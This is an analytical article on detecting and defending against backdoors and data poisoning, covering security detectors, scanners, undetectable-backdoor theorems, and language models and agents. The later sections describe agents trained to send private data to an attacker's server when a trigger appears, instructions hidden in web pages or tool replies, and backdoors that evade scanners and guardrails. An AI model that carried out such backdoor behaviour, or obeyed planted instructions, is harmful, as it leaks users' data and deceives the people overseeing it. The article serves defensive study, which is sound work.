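Before a neural network gives an answer, it turns each record into intermediate numbers called activations. When two records receive the same label for different reasons, their activations often differ. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that uses this difference. In activation clustering, the defender trains a network on the untrusted data, collects the activations of its last hidden layer and splits the activations for each label into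 two groups. When 10% of each class of handwritten digits was poisoned, this separated planted images from clean ones almost perfectly. Splitting the raw images the same way was right only 58.6% of the time.

The algorithm makes two groups whether or not anybody has poisoned the data, so the defender has to decide whether either group is suspicious. The most reliable test was to retrain the network without the suspect group and use it to classify that group. If the retrained network gives most of these records a different label, their original labels are probably false.

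Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) took a different route in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. For all records with one label, the defender averages the activations R(*x*), finds the direction *v* in which they vary most, and gives each record an outlier score:

*τ*ᵢ = ((R(*x*ᵢ) − R̄) · *v*)²

The defender guesses the largest number of records an attacker could have planted, removes one and a half times that many, starting with the highest scores, and retrains the model. In a test with small colour pictures, 250 planted images were enough to make a network misclassify more than 90% of pictures with the trigger. After removal and retraining, the network made hardly more of these mistakes than one trained on clean data.

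The method's guarantee holds if the squared distance between the average planted record and the average clean one is at least 6*σ*²/*ε*, where *σ*² is an upper limit on the spread within each group and *ε* is the planted share. The required distance is about 11*σ* when the planted share is 5% and about 775*σ* when it is 0.001%. The method may still work at shorter distances, but the guarantee no longer applies.

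Both methods rely on planted and clean records forming separate groups inside the network. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that an attacker who knows this can prepare planted images that the network groups with clean ones. Both methods then missed nearly all the planted images, and the backdoor still worked. In most of the tests in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found no planted images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel, may not produce separate groups either.

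Security data is harder still, because both harmless programs and malware come in many kinds. In *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), a study of malware detectors, activation clustering would have marked the entire malware class as poisoned, though it was clean, and it missed a backdoor planted in 0.1% of the harmless files. Activation clustering also fails to separate clean images from those that exploit accidental backdoors in normally trained models, according to *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022). Researchers are still developing these methods, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts one of them to models that process program code. But finding no suspicious groups is weak evidence that the data is clean.

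### The Norwegian experiment

Høyheim and colleagues group records by how much each feature contributes to the answer, so an analyst can see which field is responsible for a suspicious group. They report that AIT-IDSv2 has 1,919,881 flows, of which 60,360 are malicious and 1,874,880 harmless. These two counts add up to 1,935,240, which is 15,359 (0.8%) more than the stated total. The gap can hardly affect the main result, but it leaves the exact make-up of the data uncertain.

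The team planted the trigger in 1% of the data, split equally between malicious and harmless traffic. In the first experiment, the trigger was a maximum time-to-live of 66 in a flow. The second experiment also required a minimum time-to-live of 61. After training, they tested each detector on clean flows and then on flows with the trigger inserted.

| Trigger | Flows tested | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
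|---|---|---|---|
| One field | Malicious | 91.34% | 5.19% |
| One field | Harmless | 99.48% | 99.98% |
| One field | All | 99.29% | 97.79% |
| Two fields | Malicious | 90.91% | 0.00% |
| Two fields | Harmless | 99.57% | 99.99% |
| Two fields | All | 99.37% | 97.68% |

With the two-field trigger, the detector missed every attack, but overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points because only a little over 2% of the test flows were malicious. The team reports that 99.86% of attacks with the one-field trigger passed as harmless, whereas the rate calculated from the table is 94.81%. The team does not explain the difference, but the backdoor worked at either rate.

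### From contributions to a suspicious cluster

Each unit in this network passes on a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For any single record, some units are therefore switched off, and the others only multiply and add. Apart from a constant, the sum *s*ᵢ from which the model calculates the probability of an attack is then

*s*ᵢ = Σⱼ *β*ᵢⱼ · *x*ᵢⱼ

and the contribution of feature *j* to the answer for record *i* is

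*φ*ᵢⱼ = *β*ᵢⱼ · *x*ᵢⱼ

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is the value of the feature, and *β*ᵢⱼ is the slope, or how strongly the sum responds to that feature in this record. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a password-guessing attack scored +4, and the trigger contributed −8, which lowered the score to −4. An ordinary harmless flow may also score −4, but through small contributions from many features. Because the scores are the same, only the contributions distinguish the two flows.

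The researchers calculated the contributions of all 121 features for flows that the detector classified as harmless, since any hidden intrusion would be among them. They then used kernel PCA to condense each flow's 121 contributions into fewer numbers, comparing flows by the proportions between their contributions and ignoring overall size. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN grouped flows that lay close together and left out isolated ones.

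They took the largest cluster, *L*, as the detector's normal behaviour. For every other cluster, *c*, they calculated how far the average contribution of each feature differed from the norm:

*d*ⱼ = (mean of *φ*ⱼ in *c* − mean of *φ*ⱼ in *L*)²

The first experiment produced two main clusters, and the feature that differed most between them was the highest time-to-live. An analyst would not expect this field to help much in telling attacks from harmless traffic, so the team looked at its values. All 3,233 flows in the smaller cluster had the value 66, compared with 3 of the 38,642 flows in the larger one. The team then set the field to 66 in clean flows. This change caused the fall to 5.19% and confirmed that the value was a trigger.

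The two-field trigger was harder to isolate. The smaller cluster contained 3,143 flows, all with the values 61 and 66, but another 430 flows with the same values stayed in the larger cluster. Deleting only the smaller cluster would therefore miss 12% of these trigger flows. It is safer to identify the trigger from that cluster and then search the whole dataset for it.

The two clusters in the first experiment contain 41,875 flows, about 2% of the dataset, and 7.7% of these flows carry the trigger. Høyheim and colleagues do not explain why there are so few flows or why the share with the trigger is so much higher than the 1% they planted. They may have used a sample to save memory, since basic kernel PCA compares every pair of flows, which would take about 29 terabytes for the full dataset. A high share of trigger flows makes their cluster easier to find. If an attacker had poisoned 0.001%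 of the data, a random sample of this size would contain less than one trigger flow on average, too few to form a cluster.

### What the Norwegian method can't settle

The search works only if the data contains the trigger often enough. In these experiments, 1% of the data was enough, and the team did not test smaller shares. Somebody who downloads a finished model without its data cannot use the method unless they have other records that contain the trigger. Unlike many competing methods, it requires no trusted reference data.

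Høyheim and colleagues planted the triggers and trained the detectors themselves, and they suggest that an outside party plant the triggers in future tests. They used one simulated dataset and did not run other methods on it for comparison. The clusters differed less with two trigger fields than with one, so the method may be less reliable against triggers spread over many fields. The method also needs a network whose units work in the simple way described above. If rescaling the data turns the trigger value into zero, the formula gives that feature a contribution of zero, however strongly the model reacts to it.

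The method cannot distinguish a backdoor from an innocent shortcut. A detector may have learned that one time-to-live value means "harmless" simply because the only machine that produced it was never attacked. An analyst who knows the network has to judge which explanation is more likely. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns that SHAP contributions describe a statistical relationship and cannot prove malicious intent. Intent matters less when deciding whether to use the detector, because a detector that passes almost any attack containing one particular value is unsafe either way. The team's next step was to remove the responsible weights.

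### A search that also works for decision trees

Many detectors consist of decision trees, which have no activations or slopes. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a search that also works for these detectors. The team included researchers from MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the US Army Research Laboratory. The search targets clean-label attacks that hide intrusions, so it looks only at records labelled harmless. For network traffic, it groups similar records using only the 4 most important of about 1,100 features.

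The defender assumes that the largest group is clean, trains a model on it together with all the records labelled as attacks, and measures how well the model fits each remaining group. The defender then adds the best-fitting groups to the training data, retrains the model, and repeats the process until 80% of the groups have been added. Planted records tend to end up in the other 20%, because a model that has not learned the trigger fits them badly. The table shows the results for a tree-based detector on CTU-13, the public botnet capture, when the defender discarded that 20%.

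| Share of training data poisoned | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after | False-alarm rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.70% | 0.00% | 0.21% |
| 0.5% | 85.80% | 6.45% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 88.45% | 0.15% | 0.04% |
| 2% | 85.75% | 0.00% | 0.18% |
| 5% | 79.90% | 0.00% | 0.02% |

The defence removed most of the danger, but it also discarded unusual harmless records. At a false-alarm rate of 0.21%, a network with 10 million flows a day would produce about 21,000 false alarms, ten times what the analysts in the earlier example could read. On a public set of Windows programs with 2% of the data poisoned, the defence reduced the attack success rate only from 59% to 21%. Overwriting the most important values in the suspicious records, instead of discarding the records, caused fewer false alarms but let the success rate rise to 68%.

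The choice of features strongly affects how many planted files a search finds. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020), an anomaly detection algorithm found about 1% of the planted files when it used every feature. When it used only the 32 most important features, it found all 6,000 planted files in four of six tests, but also wrongly removed 11,000 to 15,500 harmless files each time. In the other two tests, which used a stealthier attack, it found at most about 200 planted files.

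Severi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could adapt to their defence too, though the attack would probably succeed less often. The smallest share of poisoned data they tested was 0.1%, a hundred times the 0.001% in the Thales experiments.

### Finding harmless records labelled as attacks

To find poisoning that causes false alarms, the defender runs the same search on records that the dataset or the detector labels as attacks. Neither search described above does this as published. Høyheim and colleagues examined only flows classified as harmless, and Severi and colleagues assumed that every record labelled as an attack was clean.

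Planted examples labelled as attacks are easier to find because there are usually far fewer attacks than harmless records. If somebody had added 1,000 harmless backup transfers, labelled as attacks, to the Norwegian dataset, the transfers would make up 1.6% of the records with that label. An analyst would need to recheck about 180 of those records at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one transfer, compared with about 5,800 records drawn from the whole dataset.

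The transfers would probably also form a cluster of their own. A cluster alone proves little, since a real attack tool can send thousands of almost identical flows. The analyst can check it with the retraining test of Chen and colleagues, which involves training a new model without the cluster. If correctly labelled backup transfers remain in the data, the new model should classify most of the 1,000 as harmless, and the analyst then knows which labels to correct.

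Retraining does not help if the attacker put the trigger into genuine attacks, such as ones sent to a honeypot, because the new model will also correctly classify them as attacks. The contributions are then a better clue, because they may show that the detector recognizes a group of attacks mainly by one odd value. The defender can insert that value into harmless flows and count how many now raise an alarm.

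## How much a clean inspection proves

A scanner is a program that examines a finished model for signs of a backdoor. Even a good scanner misses some backdoors and flags some clean models, so a buyer has to consider how common tampering is when interpreting the result.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose suppliers deliver 10,000 models and somebody has tampered with 2% of them. A scanner catches 80% of the tampered models and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real share of tampered models.

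| Models | Flagged | Passed as clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sound | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| All | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Of the 8,860 models that pass, 40 contain a backdoor, so a clean result lowers the chance of tampering from 2% to about 0.45%. A flag raises it to only 14%, because tampering is rare and most flags, like most alarms on a busy network, are false. If *p* is the share of tampered models, *s* the share of those that the scanner catches and *f* the share of sound models that it wrongly flags, then

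P(tampered | clean result) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [ *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) ]

P(tampered | flag) = *p s* / [ *p s* + (1 − *p*) *f* ]

A buyer with good reason to distrust a supplier should start from a higher *p*. If *p* is 20%, a clean result still leaves a 5.3% chance of tampering, which is more than the average buyer in this example faced before scanning. If *p* is 0.1%, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.02%, and a flag raises it to only 0.8%.

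### Attackers who can run the scanner

The 80% applies to the backdoors used to test the scanner, and an attacker may build a different kind. If the attacker tunes the backdoor until the scanner catches only 10% of tampered models, then 180 of the 200 pass, along with 8,820 sound ones. The chance of tampering after a clean result is then 2%, the same as before the scan, because the scanner flags tampered and sound models equally often.

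Many scanners are public, so an attacker can tune a backdoored model by trial and error, scanning each attempt and starting again if the scanner flags it. If the scanner catches 80% of backdoored models and the attempts are independent, this takes five models on average. A buyer who uses the same scanner with the same settings will catch none of the models that passed. A clean result would even slightly raise the chance that a model has been tampered with, to 2.2%, because the scanner still rejects some sound models.

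The buyer can make this harder by not revealing which scanner they use, or by using several. If two scanners with the rates in the table both found nothing, the chance that the model had been tampered with would fall to 0.1%, but only if the scanners' mistakes were independent. A backdoor that leaves few traces may get past both.

Attackers can also evade scanners by settling for a weaker backdoor. Reese and colleagues tested this on language models left over from the TrojAI programme, whose triggers worked less reliably than the programme's rules required. They scored each scanner by the chance that it rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, which is 50% for guessing. For models that answer questions about a text, the median scanner's score fell by less than five percentage points. For general-purpose language models, four scanners that had been perfect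 on reliable backdoors did worse, and the lowest score was close to guessing. That second test used only 12 backdoored models, none of them designed to evade scanners.

A backdoor whose trigger works only a third of the time is of little use for hiding a long intrusion, but an attacker who wants to flood analysts with false alarms can make up for it by sending more traffic.

### A backdoor that no test of the answers can find

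Attackers can adapt to the scanners available now, which leaves open whether a good enough scanner could end the contest. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some models no practical scanner can, if certain widely held assumptions in cryptography are true. Their attacker is a company that trains a model for a client. An honest company's training procedure produces a classifier *h*. The dishonest one produces a classifier *h̃* and a secret key *bk*. With the key, the attacker can turn any input *x* into a very similar input *x*′ that gets the opposite label:

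*x*′ = Activate(*x*, *bk*), with *h̃*(*x*′) ≠ *h̃*(*x*)

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test *T* gives nearly the same result for both classifiers:

P[ *T*(*h̃*) = "backdoored" ] ≈ P[ *T*(*h*) = "backdoored" ]

"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. In the black-box version of the definition, the tester can send inputs to the model and see its outputs. In the white-box version, the tester also gets all the weights.

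The black-box construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which also protect model files. The attacker takes a finished model and treats each input as two parts, a message *m* and some remaining digits *z*. The attacker then adds a routine alongside the model that checks whether *z* is a valid signature of *m*. An ordinary input practically never contains a valid signature, so the routine leaves the original model's label unchanged. To get a different label, the attacker calculates the signature of *m* with their secret key and writes it in place of *z*. The routine then finds a valid signature and replaces the label.

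The proof is short:

1. The original and the altered model give different answers only when *z* is a valid signature of *m*.
2. A tester who found an input on which they differ would therefore have produced a valid signature without the secret key.
3. Nobody can do that efficiently if the signature scheme is secure, and secure schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse.

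An accuracy test, however large, contains only inputs that don't trigger the backdoor, so it can't reveal it. Someone who reads the weights may well notice the routine that implements the backdoor, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide. But even that person could not activate it, and captured examples of its use would not help them activate it on new inputs.

### Hiding the key in random numbers

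To defeat a tester who has the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues used a simpler kind of network, in which training starts from random weights and never changes most of them. It has one hidden layer of *m* units and gives the label

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)) )

The numbers in *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are random, and training sets only the *w*ᵢ. The attacker follows the normal training procedure on the client's own data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing them from a distribution that looks ordinary but has a regular pattern along one secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. This reverses the sign of the sum and so changes the label.

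To find the backdoor, a scanner would have to tell the patterned numbers from ordinary random ones. Any scanner that could do this could also be used to find approximately shortest vectors in high-dimensional lattices, a hard problem on which cryptographers base encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The proof therefore covers future scanners as well as existing ones such as spectral signatures.

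With this backdoor, unlike the signature version, the attacker adds the same key to every input, so anyone who obtains an input both before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key and use the backdoor themselves. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoor would survive further training, which most real networks undergo.

The result exposes a gap in the check described earlier, in which the buyer retrains the model and compares the weights. If the buyer retrains with random numbers that the supplier provides, the weights will match and both copies will contain the backdoor. The buyer should choose the random numbers, or have several parties generate them together.

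### The 2026 construction for trained networks

The white-box proof did not cover networks with several trained layers, the kind most people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended it to trained image classifiers. The attacker in that paper has full control of the weights and publishes the altered model for others to download.

The attack leaves the first part of the network, which turns a picture into a list of features, as it was. It changes only the final layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before. The attacker picks a secret direction *s* that involves only a few of those outputs, about 20 out of 400 for example. They then search for a faint pattern of pixel changes that pushes the features of any picture in that direction. In each of the final layers, they change the weights *w*ⱼ leading into some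 of the units:

*w̃*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ + *η*ⱼ + *ξ*ⱼ · *s*

Here *η*ⱼ is random noise spread over all the weights of unit *j*, and *ξ*ⱼ is a single random number. On an ordinary picture, the last term has little effect because the features have only a small component along *s*. When the trigger is present, the units with the largest positive *ξ*ⱼ respond more strongly, and together they define the secret direction for the next layer. In the last layer, the attacker gives the largest *ξ*ⱼ to the label they want.

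The noise is meant to hide the last term. Choudhary and colleagues define a clean model for comparison, with the noise but without *ξ*ⱼ · *s*, and argue that noise this slight does not change the model's answers. To tell the two apart, a scanner has to decide whether the added numbers vary equally in all directions or slightly more along one unknown direction with few non-zero entries. Statisticians call this problem sparse PCA detection, and they know of no efficient method when the extra variation is small enough. The assumption that none exists rests on a conjecture about finding hidden groups in large random networks. Knowing how the attack works doesn't help the defender, because a scanner designed against it would still have to solve the same problem.

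Choudhary and colleagues tested three kinds of network on three sets of images: small colour pictures, house numbers and traffic signs. For each of the nine combinations, they compared ten backdoored models with ten clean ones. The trigger worked on at least 93% of the small colour pictures on average, but only on 61 to 75% of the traffic signs. They then ran three published scanners, which try to reconstruct a trigger, and scored them by subtracting the share of clean models flagged from the share of backdoored models flagged. A perfect scanner would score 1, and the average score was 0.12.

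| Scanner | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 | 0.21 |

Counts added up from the published rates are more informative than the averages, which ignore whether a difference was in the right direction. Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing. FeatureRE flagged either all or none of the models in most combinations, and a scanner that does this would also fail against an obvious backdoor. UNICORN may have detected something, but at these rates a clean result would lower a 2% chance of tampering only to about 1.7%.

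The backdoor reduced accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points in ResNet-18, a common type of network. The clean comparison models were as accurate as the originals, so a defender who knew what accuracy to expect could probably have picked out most of the backdoored models with an ordinary accuracy test. Under the theorem, no efficient test can do this when the layers are wide enough, so these networks were evidently outside the range where the theorem applies. In vision transformers, a newer design, the backdoor reduced accuracy by less than 1.5 points, so an accuracy test would be much less useful.

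Retraining the final layers on a few hundred clean pictures reduced the trigger's success rate from 80% to 3% for ResNet-18 on house numbers, but the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time on two of the three networks trained on small pictures. Accuracy often recovered after a single pass through the clean pictures, so a buyer might think the model was repaired.

### How far the theorems reach

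Both white-box results describe what happens as models grow, and many attack detectors are small. The Norwegian detector takes 121 numbers as input, so a secret direction in its first layer would involve about 11 of them. A well-equipped defender might be able to search all of the roughly 10¹⁵ ways to choose 11 inputs from 121. The white-box proofs also don't apply to detectors made of decision trees, although the signature construction does.

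An attacker must also be able to deliver the trigger. The theorems assume the attacker can make small changes to any part of the input, which is seldom possible with a flow record. A digital signature takes up hundreds of bits, and every one has to arrive intact. That would be hard with packet counts and timings, which vary as traffic crosses a network. It would be easier with a file or packet contents, where the attacker chooses the bytes.

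More importantly, these attackers control the weights or the random numbers used in training. An attacker who can only poison a public dataset has less power, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what such an attacker can hide. The result covers attackers who can influence training only through the labels, and it concerns the rule that decides whether an input contains the trigger. Training has to learn this rule from the poisoned examples, so a defender with equally many examples, correctly marked as containing the trigger or not, can learn it by running the same procedure.

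Kaneko tested this on four language models, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the backdoored models recognized it with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both groups of models were right about half the time, no better than chance.

This helps a buyer less than it may seem to, because the buyer has no marked examples of the trigger. Kaneko explicitly distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting whether a backdoor exists. His proof also does not cover attackers who design the poisoned inputs around a secret, as some clean-label attackers might. The result is most useful after an attack, when investigators have captured some traffic with the trigger and want to recognize the rest.

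Despite these theorems, a buyer can still check a model's provenance, and comparing hashes exposes an altered copy of a public model whatever the change does. The theorems also don't rule out methods that remove a backdoor without first finding it, and both Goldwasser's and Choudhary's groups recommend research on such methods.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

A flag is also hard to interpret because training can produce something like a backdoor by accident. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. Schools often have a soccer field and military bases seldom do, so the model may learn that a soccer field means a school. An adversary who discovered this could disguise a base by building a soccer field on it. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans or natural vulnerabilities.

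The TrojAI evaluators looked for shortcuts among clean models that at least half of the competing teams had judged to be backdoored. In nine of the first twelve rounds, such models made up 4 to 14% of the clean models. Chance could explain part of this. If four teams each wrongly flagged 10% of clean models independently, at least two would agree on about 5% of them. But the misjudged models had often gone through more adversarial training, which makes a model resist disguised inputs, and in one round half of them came from one of the eleven datasets. These patterns did not appear in every round, and the evaluators did not establish that the models contained shortcuts.

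A second experiment tested the models directly by searching for small patches that would make a traffic-sign classifier misread any sign carrying one. The evaluators found such patches for both clean and backdoored models. After they excluded patches that reproduced a planted trigger, the two groups were about equally vulnerable. None of the remaining patches worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. The evaluators concluded that natural vulnerabilities had probably not distorted the programme's scores, though they could still be dangerous.

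They also proposed a way to measure shortcuts without a scanner. For one class of object, the tester compares the model's error rates with and without some incidental feature, such as cloud cover:

*S* = (*e*₁ − *e*₂) / √[ *e*(1 − *e*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) ]

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of pictures, and *e* the error rate for both sets together. Values beyond about ±2 are unlikely to arise by chance in a single comparison. In a classifier of satellite images, the score for military facilities reached −14.3 for pictures taken between 8 and 9 o'clock, and −15.5 for a band of longitudes that includes much of the Middle East. The evaluators reported the most extreme of many comparisons, but scores this large are hard to put down to luck. The two findings may still have the same cause. Imaging satellites tend to pass over a place at a fixed local time, so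 if the hours are in universal time, the hour largely reveals the longitude.

The same comparison would work for a network detector. A tester could measure how the share of missed attacks changes with the port, the time-to-live or the office where the traffic originated. The tester needs only labelled records and a list of features to try, but will not find a trigger that never occurs in those records.

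### From a flag to a claim of sabotage

In the example at the start, 980 of the 1,140 flagged models were sound, so a buyer who accused the supplier after every flag would be wrong six times out of seven. Finding a working trigger strengthens the case, but it doesn't settle who or what put the trigger there, because natural shortcuts can also act as triggers. A success rate near 100% suggests that the trigger was planted, but a lower rate proves little, since attackers can choose to plant a weak trigger.

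An investigator can learn more by training a second model of the same design on data with a trusted history and trying the trigger on it. If the trigger works there too, the first model's behaviour could have arisen without sabotage. If it fails, tampering becomes more likely, although innocent differences between the two datasets could also explain the result. Evidence of intent has to come from outside the model, for example from planted records, labels that somebody changed without a reason, or weights that don't match the training logs.

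Even then, a careful attacker could make tampering look like an oversight to an investigator. Somebody who publishes a dataset could deliberately create a shortcut like the accidental ones described earlier, by including one machine with an unusual setting and never attacking it. Every record and label would be genuine.

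## Language models that sort and investigate alerts

The detectors described so far label or score each record, and an analyst decides what to do about it. Companies now sell large language models, which read and write text, to do part of the analyst's work. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) notes that analysts spend much of their time reading mixed evidence, connecting weak signals and writing short judgements. Products such as Microsoft Security Copilot and Google Security AI Workbench apply language models to the alerts and logs that other security tools collect. These models can rank alerts, summarize the logs behind an alert and propose a response. A model that can also use tools is an agent, and can, for example, look up an address or block an account itself.

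Less is public about military use of language models to sort and investigate alerts. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon is adopting commercial language models through its GenAI.mil platform, but doesn't mention alerts. The closest case is the Army's use of AI agents on its part of the defence network, with a human in the loop.

The studies discussed here used general-purpose models, or agents that serve customers and browse websites. None planted a backdoor in a model that sorts alerts, so applying their results to a security operations centre requires some inference.

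### Triggers made of words

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as one that switches between two ways of choosing a reply *y* to a text *x*:

P(*y* | *x*) = P_target(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains the trigger *T*, and P_base(*y* | *x*) otherwise

A detector that passes every flow with a time-to-live of 66 fits the same description, but a language model gives the attacker a wider choice of both *T* and *y*. Early attacks used odd words or strings as triggers. More recent ones use phrases that blend into ordinary text, according to *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026). Reese and colleagues add abstract concepts and conversational context to the list of triggers. For example, a model could treat every alert about one supplier's software as routine.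 An analyst who searched those alerts for a shared odd value would not find one.

An attacker can also deliver the trigger more easily than a particular value in a flow record, because logs contain text that outsiders write, such as the username in a failed login or the address of a requested web page. A trigger phrase can therefore reach the model word for word.

The reply *y* can be an action as well as a label. A backdoored agent could close an alert, send the case file to an outside server or disconnect a healthy machine. For an agent, the attack success rate is the share of tasks containing the trigger in which it takes the action the attacker chose.

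### The 250-document study

Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of text, mostly from the public web (pretraining), then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many planted documents an attacker needs to poison a model. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight. The other half, all of the two smallest sizes, trained on half or twice that amount. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

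The team measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from those before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. The rise exceeded 200 in models of every size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of documents needed hardly depended on the amount of clean text, probably because clean text, like clean flow records, doesn't contain the trigger. A screening rule that tolerates a fixed percentage of bad data is therefore misleading. If it allowed 0.001%, about 1,500 poisoned documents could enter the largest model's training data, six times the number needed for the attack.

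The largest model in the experiments had 13 billion weights, although ExecutiveGov describes the result as applying to a model "of any size". Gibberish is also easy to notice. If an agent wrote nonsense about an alert, the analyst would go back to the raw logs, so the attack might disrupt the work but would hide little. In a second pretraining experiment, the team taught a model to switch from English to German, which is just as easy to notice.

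Souly and colleagues tested harmful behaviour only in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model answer dangerous requests that it otherwise refused. The number of planted examples again mattered most, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This result is more relevant than the gibberish result to an organization that fine-tunes a model on its own past cases, because the organization can check that smaller dataset itself.

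The study doesn't show that a backdoor from pretraining would reach a finished product. Further clean pretraining slowly weakened the German backdoor, and the team did not fine-tune its poisoned models into assistants. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), a gibberish backdoor survived this fine-tuning, but that attack poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, about 600 times the share poisoned for the 13-billion-weight model.

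The team also didn't try to get documents into anyone else's training data. Its paper cites an estimate by Carlini's group that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which is far more than 250 documents. But a developer who filters out unreadable text before training would probably remove gibberish, so an attacker would need documents that look normal.

### Three ways to poison an agent

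In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested backdoors meant to make an agent send private information to the attacker's server when a trigger appeared. Agents learn from traces, which record what an agent saw and did at each step of a task. Developers often collect traces by letting a stronger model, the teacher, do the tasks. The team used two public test environments. In τ-Bench, the agent serves customers of a shop or an airline, and in WebArena, it uses websites.

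| Point of compromise | What the attacker controls | Poisoned share, customer service / web | Attack success rate, customer service / web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training traces | Some of the examples | 2.5% / 1% | 97.1% / 99.1% |
| Base model | The weights that a developer downloads and fine-tunes | 50% / 25%, then clean training | above 90% / 100% |
| Training environment | A tool or web page that the teacher uses | 5% / 2.3% | 100% / 91.7% |

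The third route does not require access to the dataset. The attacker hides an instruction in a web page or a tool's reply, the teacher follows it, and the developer collects the resulting trace as a good example. An agent trained on such traces learns to follow the instruction whenever it appears.

The backdoor's success rate rose abruptly with the number of poisoned traces. In customer service, 40 traces had no effect, 80 gave a success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97%. Removing 20 of the 100 traces would therefore have disabled the backdoor almost completely, although an attacker who expects screening can plant more.

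Ordinary performance tests did not reveal the backdoor. In the training-environment experiment, fine-tuning on the poisoned traces raised the share of customer-service tasks completed from 23% to 44%, so the agent would look better to a buyer. A backdoor that interrupts the task is easier to notice. When the team made the agent open the attacker's website instead, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. A backdoor that makes an alert-sorting agent wrongly close a case is harder to notice, because the agent appears to have finished its work.

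Later training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. The customer-service model was trained on 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples, and the web model on a clean version of the data originally used to poison it. But the team had poisoned these base models at rates of 25 to 50%, so the result is weaker evidence about a backdoor planted with a hundred traces. In a separate test with a 5% poisoning rate, the team rewarded the agent for completing clean tasks. It completed more of them, but the attack success rate stayed above 99%. The trigger never occurred in that training, so the agent lost no reward for leaking data.

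### Why the screening tools failed

Boisvert and colleagues first screened the training data with four guardrail models, which read text and flag harmful content. The best of them caught 7.8% of the directly poisoned traces, and it flagged 51.8% of the clean customer-service traces because they contained addresses and card numbers. Sending data to a server can be a normal step in a task, so a guardrail that checks steps one at a time has little evidence to distinguish a malicious step from a normal one.

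Hidden instructions were sometimes easier to spot. One guardrail, AprielGuard, found 69.3% of the web traces that contained them and flagged no clean ones. That would leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned traces. Boisvert and colleagues think those are enough for an attack because 225 was the smallest number that had any effect. But the smallest number for which they report a high success rate on the web is 454, so they haven't shown that 380 would be enough.

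Two guardrails that inspected the agent as it worked barely helped. In the training-environment experiment, the customer-service attack still succeeded every time with either guardrail. The web attack succeeded 92% of the time without a guardrail, 85% with one and 93% with the other.

The team also tried Watch the Weights on the backdoored base models. This tool compares a fine-tuned model's weights with the original ones and flags tasks that strongly activate the main changes. It flagged every attack, but also 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless web tasks. Boisvert and colleagues attribute these false alarms to the data used to define normal behaviour, which differed from the real tasks. A security centre would have to calibrate such a tool on its own cases and then check how many harmless ones it still flags.

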